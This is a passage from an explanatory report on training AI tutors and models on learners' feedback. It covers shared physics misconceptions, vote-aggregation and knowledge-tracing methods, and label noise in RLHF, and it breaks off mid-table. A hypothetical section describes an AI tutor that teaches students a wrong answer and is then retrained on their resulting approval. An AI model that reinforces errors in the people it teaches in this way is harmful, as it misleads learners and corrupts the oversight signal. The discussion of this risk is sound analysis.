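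Learners also find it hard to notice when an AI tutor is wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes two kinds of error. Most students should notice if a tutor rejects "0.30 euros" because the expected answer was "30 cents", but a well-written, incorrect explanation of a concept is much harder to spot.

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often learners notice factual errors. The researchers planted mistakes in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics, gave 177 learners a textbook and access to search engines, and paid a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some checked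 a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't work for someone who knows little about the subject or already believes the error.

In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made them less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on how much they learned.

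Help may make people's judgements more accurate without improving their skill. The MIT Media Lab reports a study in which an AI chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it, but on average their skills did not improve over time. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants better labels, but the learners will keep needing help.

### What to ask learners

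The first row of this table is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and the third is based on the judgement of researchers who examined the tutor's errors.

| Question | Can a learner usually answer it reliably? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which step could you not follow? | Yes | The learner has direct knowledge of this, but a step can be clear and still be wrong. |
| What did you want, and did you get it? | Yes, for themselves | Only 47.9% of the feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined applied to everyone. |
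| Did the tutor reject your answer because of its format? | Usually | The mismatch is easy to see. |
| What might be missing or need checking? | Sometimes, as a suggestion | Weak models' comments helped strong ones in Jin and colleagues' tests, but misleading comments did not. |
| Does this hint cover every mistake? | Often not | A third of students' revisions made a complete hint incomplete, even with a correct program beside it. |
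| Which side is right about an unfamiliar topic? | Only slightly better than chance, even after a debate | Carro and colleagues' participants were right 57.6% of the time. |
| Is this well-written explanation correct? | No | Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error. |

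## Do learners make the same mistakes or different ones?

Pooling and most reliability estimates work when learners make different mistakes, but they can fail when most of a class makes the same one. Physics teachers have collected some of the best data on how often that happens.

### A test on which the wrong answer often wins

The Force Concept Inventory (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) is a 30-question test of basic mechanics. Each question has five options, and many of the wrong ones match known misconceptions. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (Maries and Singh, 2013) reports the share of University of Pittsburgh students who chose each option. In physics courses that used algebra but not calculus, 601 students took the test before traditional teaching and 899 took it afterwards.

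One question describes a lift that a cable pulls upwards at constant speed. The cable's pull exactly balances gravity, because an object at constant velocity has no net force on it. Most students think the cable must pull harder than gravity does. These are the percentages for that question and three others:

| Question | Correct, before | Top wrong answer, before | Correct, after | Top wrong answer, after |
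|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck hits car: which exerts more force? | 26 | 73 | 60 | 39 |
| Lift rises at constant speed: how do the forces compare? | 8 | 60 | 24 | 62 |
| Ball moves round a frictionless channel: which forces act on it? | 10 | 31 | 24 | 44 |
| Drifting rocket fires its engine at right angles to its path: where does it go? | 35 | 23 | 33 | 38 |

Teaching reversed the result on the truck question. On the lift question, the share of correct answers tripled, but the misconception didn't become less common, because the less popular wrong answers declined instead. On the rocket question, a misconception became more common than the right answer during the course.

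Across all 30 questions, the most popular answer was wrong on 14 before teaching and 10 afterwards, so a class vote would have scored 53% and then 67%. The average student scored about 35% before and 51% after. Pooling answers beat the average student both times, but adding more voters from the same courses would not raise the vote's score much.

Ordinary coursework probably produces fewer shared errors than this test, because its designers chose wrong options that would tempt people. But the lift result isn't unique to Pittsburgh's courses. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) groups wrong answers that reflect the same idea. Averaged over the lift question and a similar one about pushing a box, 42% of men and 37% of women still chose the misconception after teaching.

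### Three methods on the lift question

A majority vote among the 899 students returns the misconception by about 557 votes to 216.

Weighting students by reliability could in principle reverse that. With five options, and mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong ones, the best weight for a student who is right with probability p is log[4p/(1 − p)]. Suppose the students who answered the lift question correctly score 75% on the whole test, and those with the misconception score 45%, which is roughly consistent with the class average. Their weights are 2.48 and 1.19. For every 100 students, the right answer gets 24 × 2.48, or about 60 points, and the misconception still gets more, with 62 × 1.19, or about 74. For the right answer to win, the students who chose it would have to score about 84% on the whole test.

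That calculation uses real test scores, which require an answer key. Without one, an algorithm like Dawid and Skene's starts by scoring everyone against the most popular answers. A student who understood mechanics perfectly would match the popular answer on only 20 of the 30 questions, while a student who held every popular misconception and knew everything else would match all 30. Even if everyone who got the lift question right were perfect, and the rest of the class matched the popular answers 55% of the time, the weighted vote would favour the misconception by about 98 to 50. Later rounds might correct the result on questions where the vote was close, such as the one about the rocket, but they are unlikely to correct it on the lift question.

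A model that learned only from these answers would also favor the misconception, giving it a probability of 62%, compared with 24% for the right answer. Knowledge of Newton's laws from pretraining could prevent this, depending on how much the later training changed the model.

### Wrong rules in algebra

In algebra, a mistake can be systematic for one student without being common to the class. Researchers studying secondary-school students in the 1980s and 1990 catalogued "mal-rules", wrong procedures that a student applies consistently. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several that apply to the equation 3x = 12. A student might divide the wrong way round and get ¼, add the numbers and get 15, subtract them and get −9, or divide only one side and get 12.

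Payne and Squibb found in 1990 that some mal-rules were much more common than others, even within one school. If all the mal-rules were equally common, the wrong votes would be split among them and the right answer, 4, would usually win.

### What a model learns from a consistent mistake

Training on a misconception can also worsen a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve linear equations with at least 90% accuracy. They then trained it on worked solutions that contained one mal-rule. One such rule is to add the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it, so 3(x + 2) becomes 3 + (x + 2).

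After 800 examples, the model made this mistake in about 90% of the problems where it could apply, and its accuracy across all problem types had fallen to 23%. Even on problems where the rule could not apply, accuracy fell from 64% after 100 examples to 20% after 3,200. The model learned some rules much more easily than others. After 100 examples, it divided only one side of an equation 95% of the time, but even after 3,200 examples it followed another rule, about multiplying products, only 9% of the time.

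For most rules, adding one correct solution for every four flawed ones was often enough for the model to solve other problems correctly again, although it still made the error on problems where the misconception applied.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 study extended this work to three models. When they taught a model ten mal-rules at once, with 100 to 800 examples of each, its accuracy at solving problems correctly rose from 93% to 98%. They suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model tell correct answers from wrong ones. If so, the many misconceptions in a real class could help developers. But the researchers tested whether the models could solve problems correctly when asked to, and reproduce each error separately, whereas learners' feedback doesn't identify which answers contain a misconception.

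The form of the feedback mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues removed the working and trained models on the wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the intended mistake less than 30% of the time, however many examples they were trained on. Unlike a worked solution, a final answer doesn't show where the error enters. But with ten mal-rules, training on final answers alone also made the models worse at solving problems correctly.

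Similar damage appears outside algebra. Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on 648 tutoring conversations about biology. One version learned to write the student's turns and another the tutor's. These are their accuracies, in percent:

| Test | Before training | Trained on tutor's turns | Trained on student's turns | Student's turns, marked |
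|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 32.9 | 34.6 | 23.8 | 29.3 |
| School science (ARC) | 53.2 | 52.1 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.0 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 51.5 |

In the last column, special markers surrounded everything the student wrote, which recovered part of the loss. The tutor version shows that the subject matter and conversational format did not cause the decline, but imitating a student's uncertain manner might have. The stable general-knowledge score suggests that the model had not simply forgotten facts.

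Varied errors seem to do much less harm. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes fine-tuning on worked reasoning in which another model had invented formulas and relied on false lemmas. Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points when a quarter of the examples were flawed, and by 9 points, the largest drop, when all of them were. The comparison with the algebra studies is only suggestive because the tasks and models differ.

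*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares the two cases directly. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one his program could have produced. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

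When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer in 59% of test pairs. When one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, that fell to 49%, which is about chance. Models of up to 3 billion parameters also did better with random errors than with errors that followed a rule. The model's preference then depended on which answer was more common. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, it preferred the false answer in 72% of test pairs, and at four to one, in 90%.

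One exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution. The correct version kept 56% of the probability, and Krestnikov could not explain why. His models had no other source of mathematics, so the experiment shows how training on conflicting answers affects a model that has no prior knowledge to choose between them.

### Asking learners what others will answer

A vote contains more information if each voter also predicts how the others will vote. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than voters predicted.

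Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, explain it with illustrative numbers. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes even though it isn't. The people who say yes expect 90% to agree with them. The 40% who say no know that this is a common mistake, so they expect 60% to make it. The average prediction for "yes" is

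0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.

Only 60% vote yes, which is fewer than predicted. "No" gets 40% when people predicted 22%, so the method chooses "no", the correct answer.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) uses people's predictions of how others will vote, along with the votes themselves, to infer the right answer. If 80% of people would choose A when A is right, and 70% would choose it when B is right, then a 70% vote for A is evidence for B. The votes alone don't reveal those two percentages, but people's predictions can. The formal proof assumes that voters know how often people would give each answer in each case, and that those who hold the right answer consider it more probable than anyone else does. Because the method relies on these assumptions and on information beyond the votes, the earlier proof that agreement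 cannot reveal a shared error still stands.

According to MIT, the method made 22.2% fewer errors in tests than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. McCoy and Prelec's statistical version performed well on data from seven studies, with questions ranging from the price of art to the diagnosis of skin lesions. Hosseini and colleagues asked 720 online workers to rank countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Combining votes with predictions beat conventional voting, even when neither votes nor predictions alone were better than guessing. They used 15 questions with known answers to set the method up, so it needed a few trusted labels.

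The method's success in a physics class depends on whether the students who know the answer can foresee the common mistake. Among the Pittsburgh students who chose one of the two leading answers to the lift question, 72% chose the misconception. Suppose the students who chose it expect 80% of the others to agree with them. If the students who are right expect 70% to make the mistake, the average prediction is 77%, so the misconception is less popular than predicted and the method picks the right answer. If they expect only 30% to make it, the average prediction is 66% and the method picks the misconception. In this example, the method picks the right answer only if the students who are right expect just over half of the others, or more, to make the mistake.

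Even teachers often can't do this. Maries and Singh asked 30 physics instructors which wrong answer to each question would be most common after teaching. 87% identified it on the lift question, but only 57% did on the question about pushing a box at constant speed, which tests the same misconception, and 30% did on the question about the ball in the channel. For a question about a chair at rest on a floor, about 45% of the instructors expected the most common mistake to be that no forces act on the chair, but 1% of students gave that answer. Teaching experience made no difference, although graduate students did better after discussing the questions in small groups.

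Students who recently held a misconception might be better than their instructors at predicting it in others, but people also tend to expect others to agree with them. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which researchers asked undergraduates to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing predicted that 61% of students would be willing, and those who refused predicted 30%. A student who finds the lift question obvious may likewise underestimate how many classmates get it wrong.

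### Experts among guessers

Some methods promise to find a few experts in a crowd that mostly doesn't know the answers. Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, do it by measuring how often each pair of people agrees. Suppose every question has five options, experts are right 80% of the time, and everyone else guesses. Two guessers agree on 20% of questions, and so do a guesser and an expert. Two experts agree on

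0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 65%

of questions. Their algorithm repeatedly removes the person who agrees least with those who remain, then picks the stage at which the remaining group was most tightly knit. On six difficult quizzes, on subjects such as medicine, Chinese and Pokémon, this improved on majority voting and other standard methods.

Li and colleagues earlier proposed a related method in which people vote on sets of several questions. Experts often agree on a whole set, while guessers rarely do.

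Both methods assume that people who don't know the answer disagree with each other, but students who share a misconception agree. After teaching, two randomly chosen Pittsburgh students would both give the popular wrong answer to the lift question 38% of the time and both give the right answer 6% of the time. Many would also agree on the box question, because the same misconception leads to the wrong answer there. An algorithm that looks for a group whose members often agree could easily select these students as the experts.

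### Which subjects and stages produce shared errors

Learners most often make the same mistake when everyday experience misleads them all in the same way. People find that a box stops when they stop pushing it, so many conclude that motion needs a constant push, and 60% of the Pittsburgh students made the same mistake on the lift question before the course began. Errors vary more when experience offers no answer. The language learners in Yoo and colleagues' study misread only a few items in the same way, and algebra students use several different incorrect rules, though some are much more common than others.

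Partial knowledge can make errors more alike. Before teaching, the Pittsburgh students' wrong answers about the ball in the channel were split among three options (31%, 29% and 25%). Afterwards, 44% chose the same one. These students had learned that the channel pushes on the ball, but still believed that a separate force drives it forwards. A developer who collected feedback after the course would get more correct answers to this question, but also more agreement on one wrong answer.

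Chrysostomou, Carleschi and colleagues (2021), in *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, report a similar pattern among 353 first-year students in Johannesburg. They looked at questions with a tempting option that is right except for one false statement. On a question about a puck on a frictionless surface, 63% of physics majors chose that option, while 40% of trainee teachers chose one wrong answer and 26% chose another. But only 19 physics majors took the test, and their answers were more scattered than the trainee teachers' on the question about the ball in the channel.

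Among better-prepared students, the right answer is usually more common than the misconception. Maries and Singh also tested students in calculus-based physics courses, who had the same common misconceptions but held them less often. The most popular answer in that group was wrong on 11 questions before teaching and on 3 afterwards. One of those 3 was the lift question, on which 46% still chose the most popular wrong answer and 44% chose the right one.

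Even stronger learners can make the same mistakes, because they can have the same gaps in knowledge. This may be why the chess model trained on the strongest group of players failed to surpass them, and it is why many of the Hamburg graders gave full marks to some worthless solutions.

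## Can reliability be tracked while people are still learning?

Most methods for estimating reliability give each annotator a single score. That suits an expert, whose skill barely changes during a job, but a learner is supposed to improve. Suppose a student guesses on two-option questions for the first half of a course and is right 90% of the time in the second half. Her average accuracy is 70%, which gives each of her votes a weight of 0.85. Her early votes should have had a weight of zero, and her later ones 2.20.

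Improvement is also uneven. A student can master the order of operations in September and still confuse fractions in December. Learners sometimes learn from the feedback task, as in Yoo and colleagues' study, where language learners tended to improve in vocabulary and grammar as they labelled.

### Knowledge tracing

Tutoring software faces a similar problem, because it has to decide when a student is ready to move on. The classic solution is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the mid-1990s for a tutor that taught programming. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and estimates the probability from the student's right and wrong answers. Four numbers describe each skill:

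- Initial knowledge: the chance that a student knows the skill before practising it.
- Learning (T): the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up at each practice question.
- Guess (G): the chance of a right answer from a student who doesn't know the skill.
- Slip (S): the chance of a wrong answer from a student who does.

Write L for the current probability that the student knows the skill. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after each answer:

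after a right answer: L × (1 − S) / [L × (1 − S) + (1 − L) × G]

after a wrong answer: L × S / [L × S + (1 − L) × (1 − G)].

The student may also have learned something from the question, so the last step is

next L = new probability + (1 − new probability) × T.

Suppose a student called Fay does three sums that test the order of operations. She gets the first wrong and the other two right. Initial knowledge is 30%, T is 20%, G is 20% and S is 10%:

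| Fay's answer | L before | After the answer | After the chance to learn | Weight of her next verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30% | 5% | 24% | 0.39 |
| Right | 24% | 59% | 67% | 1.20 |
| Right | 67% | 90% | 92% | 1.89 |

The last column shows how a developer could use the estimate. After each sum, Fay judges whether an AI's solution to a similar one is correct. If students who know the skill judge such solutions correctly 90% of the time, and those who don't know it do so 50% of the time, her expected accuracy is 0.9 × L + 0.5 × (1 − L), which determines the weight of her verdict. Her verdict after the third sum counts almost five times as much as the one after the first.

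Students with a misconception, however, don't guess. If those who work from left to right judge the AI's solutions correctly only 5% of the time, Fay's expected accuracy after the first sum is 25% and her weight is −1.07, so her approval counts against the solution. Unlike an analysis of agreement, knowledge tracing can cope with a shared error, because the tutor has the answers to its own exercises. The developer would still need some checked verdicts to find out how often students without the skill judge wrongly.

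Researchers do not appear to have tested this kind of weighting on learners' ratings of AI answers. The nearest precedent is Piech and colleagues' grading model, where tying each student's reliability to their own homework score helped only slightly. Doing a sum is also a different skill from judging an explanation of it, so L may be a poor guide to the reliability of some kinds of feedback.

The standard version of knowledge tracing makes the strong assumptions that all students share the same four numbers, each skill is independent of the others, and nobody forgets (*Learning meets Assessment*, 2018). *StanBKT*, a software package for fitting these models, includes some extensions that add forgetting and others that let guess and slip rates vary from question to question (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

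They also warn that different values can fit the same data equally well. For example, suppose nobody knows the skill at first and the guess rate is 41%, with T and S unchanged. The model then predicts the same share of right answers in the class at every step as it did with the original numbers, but Fay's final L is 74% instead of 92%. Enough sequences of individual students' answers can distinguish the two versions. When data are sparse, Pradhan and colleagues recommend estimating students or skills together, so that each estimate also uses data from the others.

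Help from a tutor also complicates the estimate. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study of a reading tutor in which help increased learning but also changed how often students guessed correctly. If a hint raises the guess rate on Fay's third sum to 60%, her right answer raises L from 67% to only 75%, before any further learning. An unaided right answer would have raised it to 90%.

### Tracking accuracy from the labels themselves

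Other methods track annotators' accuracy without a separate set of exercises. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) studies volunteers who looked for possible exploding stars in astronomical images. Its basic method estimates a confusion matrix for each volunteer, starting from a few imaginary earlier answers so that one or two real ones cannot produce an extreme result. An extension lets the matrix change over time. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) reports that its method tracked annotators' accuracy well without any trusted labels and produced more accurate labels than a majority vote of all the annotators.

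Any method that tracks reliability while people are learning has to give old answers less weight, which leaves less data for each estimate. An estimate from a learner's last ten answers, for example, is as rough as one from ten gold questions, so an improvement from 60% to 75% would be hard to detect.

Without trusted labels, an algorithm that measures reliability by agreement can lower learners' scores when they improve. For example, a Pittsburgh physics student who gave up the misconception about the lift would go from agreeing with most classmates to agreeing with about a quarter of them.

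The astronomy project Space Warps tracked its volunteers' reliability by testing them as they worked. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 37,000 people searched for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The organisers mixed in simulated lenses and images known to contain none, and told volunteers immediately whether they had judged these correctly. According to *Space Warps II* (2015), after every test image, software updated the volunteer's confusion matrix, an estimate of how often they classified each kind of image correctly, and used it to weight their other classifications.

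*Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020) describes a later search that tested volunteers most often at the start. Test images made up one in three of the first 15 images, one in five of the next 25 and one in ten after that, so a volunteer saw about ten in the first 40. This gives beginners the most teaching and gives the software an early estimate of their skill.

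Even so, the original scoring is slow to reflect improvement, because it uses the fraction of all test images that a volunteer has judged correctly. Someone who misses four of the first five simulated lenses and then spots the next five still scores only about 60%.

### What improvement reveals about a goal

How someone improves can be evidence of what they are trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to infer a goal from behaviour, assumes that the person already acts almost optimally. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) instead observe someone who is improving and look for the goal that explains the changes in their behaviour.

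Imagine a chess beginner who avoids a strong opening because they would mishandle the positions it leads to. A method that assumed expertise would conclude that the opening is bad. Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner values each move according to how well they were playing before the improvement. With π₁ and π₂ for the learner's probabilities of each action before and after it, they prove that a reward consistent with the change is

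reward = α × log π₂(action) + α × γ × average KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) in the next situation.

Here α is how random the learner's choices are, and γ is how much the learner values later rewards. The second term uses the change in behaviour at the next step to separate an action's immediate reward from what followed it. The result may differ from the true reward, but only in ways that don't change the best behaviour. The proof requires exact knowledge of both sets of probabilities and of how actions lead to new situations.

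In a small simulated maze, Jacq and colleagues had an observer infer the reward from two stages of a learner's training, one improvement apart. The learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72, and the observer reached the maximum, 5.68. They then tested four simulated robots, giving the observer only samples of what the learner did. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed performance and 1 is its last, the observer scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 on three robots but −0.99 on the fourth, a hopping robot. That robot often fell over early in training, and the observer may have inferred that falling was rewarded.

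Later work changes the assumptions about how the learner improves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) considers learners that adjust their behaviour in small steps towards higher reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs to observe only the learner's actions and the situations they occurred in, but it assumes the observer knows the size of the steps, which a developer does not know for a student.

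Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer with weaker assumptions. They first consider a learner whose average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. An observer who predicts that the learner's latest choice is the best one will have a total loss at most slightly more than the learner's own. But no method is guaranteed to recover how good the other options are. Once someone has settled on explanation A, their choices may not show whether B is nearly as good or useless.

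An observer can infer more from a learner who keeps making mistakes, provided the learner chooses worse options less often in a regular way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, the observer can recover the relative rewards from how often the learner chooses each option. They conjecture, but have not proved, similar guarantees for two other measures of success.

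This research concerns goals, but a developer might try the same idea on facts by looking for the answer that gains support as a class learns. On the lift question, the right answer gained 16 percentage points between the tests before and after teaching, while the misconception gained 2, so the trend points to the right answer even though the vote does not. But on the rocket question, the right answer lost 2 points and a misconception gained at least 15. The method therefore works only if learners are improving on the question being asked. The two tests also covered different numbers of students, so some of these changes in support may reflect who took them.

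### Helping people discover what they prefer

A student may not yet know whether diagrams or worked examples help them more. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. In each round, the person asks for an option, and a robot provides either that option or another. The person then sees the reward, but the robot sees only the requests.

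Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can help if the person most often requests the option with the best average result so far. The robot occasionally tries every option, less often as time passes, and otherwise provides the one the person has requested most. Together they eventually choose the best option almost all the time.

Without those trials, they can get stuck. Suppose a student knows that worked examples are fairly useful, but the first few diagrams happen to be poor. So the student asks for worked examples, the tutor provides what the student usually requests, and neither finds out that most diagrams are better. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when a person always requests the option that has looked best so far and the robot treats the most frequent request as the person's true preference.

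They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds, in which each success was worth one point. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward:

| How the simulated person learns | Robot trained for this way of learning | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
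| Picks each option in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |

In three of the four cases, treating a learner as if they had nothing left to learn was worse than giving no help. The person in the second row learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because the robot can tell from each request whether the last option worked. This suggests that an immediate reaction, such as asking for a different kind of explanation, could be more useful to a tutor than a considered rating. The experiments involved no real people, and a robot trained to help someone who learns in a different way sometimes did harm.

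### When a system teaches the people who rate it

An AI tutor could teach students a mistake and then be trained on their approval of it. Suppose that 55% of every new class believes that 6 + 4 × 5 is 50, and the rest know that it is 26. A tutor trained on the majority's ratings teaches 50 and convinces a third of the students who knew better. Now 70% of the class approves of the wrong answer, so the next version of the tutor is trained on ratings that favor 50 even more strongly. The developer sees growing agreement, although each new class still arrives split 55 to 45.

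Tracking reliability could make this worse. If the tutor also writes the answer key, knowledge tracing counts 50 as correct. Students who have picked up the mistake then get the highest weights, while those who resist it appear not to have learned the skill.

Good evidence supports the first half of this loop. The studies of planted errors and one-sided AI advice found that learners rarely report a chatbot's mistakes and that bad advice often overturns correct judgements. Chan and colleagues proved that a person and a system can reinforce a poor choice, but the cause in their proof is too little experimentation, not false teaching. None of these studies followed an error from a tutor to its students and back into a retrained model, so the full loop remains a conjecture.

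Space Warps had a milder version of this problem. Marshall and colleagues expected volunteers to find lenses that resembled the simulated ones, and they had left out simulations likely to be hard to spot. Their estimate that the search found over 90% of lenses came from volunteers' performance on the training images, so it applies only to lenses of that kind. They also pointed out that people can imagine lenses unlike those they have seen, and a companion study checked the results against lenses astronomers already knew about.

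A developer could check for the loop by collecting some ratings from students who have not used the tutor. In the example, these students would still favour 50 by 55 to 45, so their ratings would not correct the original error, but they would show that the tutor had added 15 points to it. The developer could find the error itself by using exercises whose answers come from a calculator or a program's tests.

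### When there is enough data

Ratings alone are rarely enough to track one person's reliability. A typical Berkeley student gave only four or five. Even if an expert checked them all, the estimated accuracy of a student who was right 70% of the time would have a standard error of more than 20 percentage points, and an estimate of how that accuracy had changed would be even less precise. A steady bias is easier to track. Piech and colleagues found that graders' biases persisted between assignments (a correlation of 0.33) more than their reliability did.

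Tracking reliability is more practical when a tutor also records students' exercise results. At Berkeley, each submission passes or fails its tests whether or not the student rates the explanation, so a developer could estimate a student's skill from far more than four or five results. But the exercises would have to cover the same skill as the feedback, and most courses divide their exercises among many skills.

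Tracking reliability can also work for a few very active people. In Space Warps, about 1% of volunteers made 90% of the contribution, so the project could rely mainly on people whose skill it had tested many times.

For everyone else, a developer can track the class's accuracy instead of each person's. Checking 100 ratings from each stage of a course would give an estimate of the class's accuracy at that stage with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That would be enough to give ratings from the final weeks more weight than those from the first, but it would not show which students learned faster.

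## Does training hard on poor feedback make errors worse?

Some errors will remain in learners' feedback however carefully a developer weights it, so the developer also has to decide how hard to train on it. A developer can train harder by running more rounds or by reducing the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A related technique, best-of-N, leaves the model unchanged but has it write N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. All three methods push the answers further towards whatever the feedback rewards, including errors.

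### How reliable human comparisons are

Many of the standard figures are several years old. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a 2023 finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were wrong. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a large set of comparisons the company released in 2022.

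Two people who agree 63% of the time could each be right about 75% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The 75% estimate assumes that one answer in each pair is always better, and that both people make independent mistakes at the same rate. It can't separate mistakes from differences in taste, and shared mistakes would raise agreement.

Newer studies give a similar range. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers compared replies from HH-RLHF and agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among its annotators on 300 pairs.

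People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave on pairs of similar prompts in PRISM, a widely used dataset. The typical annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of the pairs.

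Asking annotators for reasons may not expose the problem. On some trials, Wu asked workers to justify their choice but showed them the reply they had rejected. Workers failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus. The worker then saw the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information". The page showed only one reply at a time, so the result may reflect poor memory more than poor judgement. But it suggests that a student's sensible explanation of a rating is weak evidence that the rating was sound.

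### What scattered errors cost

Gao and colleagues measured how wrong comparisons affect the finished model. They treated a large reward model's scores as correct, then introduced errors by flipping comparisons at random, making mistakes more likely on pairs with similar scores, or adding random errors to the scores. They trained a smaller model on the comparisons with DPO and used the large reward model to judge whether its answers had improved. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying in conversations.

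At noise rates below 30%, another 10 percentage points of wrong comparisons lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% but made it worse at 50%.

All three kinds of error did similar harm, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the error rate mattered more than the kind. However, the errors of each kind were scattered and didn't follow a consistent rule, such as preferring long answers.

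Discarding pairs with similar scores helped against the second and third kinds, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are equally common on easy and difficult pairs. The researchers took these scores from the model that defined the truth, so a developer with only learners' feedback would have to estimate them and would probably gain less.

Wu found that standard checks can miss this kind of damage. He trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping some of its labels. In a model with 86 million parameters, flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the difference took about 33%. But the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply had fallen by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped,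 and was still above 61% with 30% flipped.

With half of the labels swapped, the smaller model's scores correlated more strongly with reply length. When it was used to choose the best of up to 64 replies, its choices scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for the chosen replies still rose as the number of options increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the replies were improving.

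The damage also depends on which pairs contain the errors. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the reward model lost almost all of its signal. Reversing the 30% with the clearest winners did much less damage. Gao and colleagues' second kind of error also fell mostly on close pairs, but at worst it made their labels random, while Wu reversed every one. Learners are likely to make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so it matters whether they guess on those pairs or consistently choose the worse answer.

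### Why a predictable error grows

Feedback with scattered errors still favors the better answer, though by a smaller margin, so training harder can bring out the right answer. Errors that follow a rule are more dangerous because the model can learn when the rule applies.

Suppose two classes each choose the wrong explanation 40% of the time. In the first, the errors are spread evenly, so the right explanation gets 60% of the votes on every question. In the second, students judge explanations of their own work. On half the questions they have no answer in mind, and 80% of them choose the right explanation. On the other half they have already stated a wrong answer, and only 40% choose the explanation that corrects them.

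In both cases, the model starts out wrong 20% of the time on every question. The ideal RLHF solution then gives these percentages of wrong answers:

| Penalty τ | Scattered errors | Second class: no stated answer | Second class: wrong answer stated | Second class: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 16.6 |
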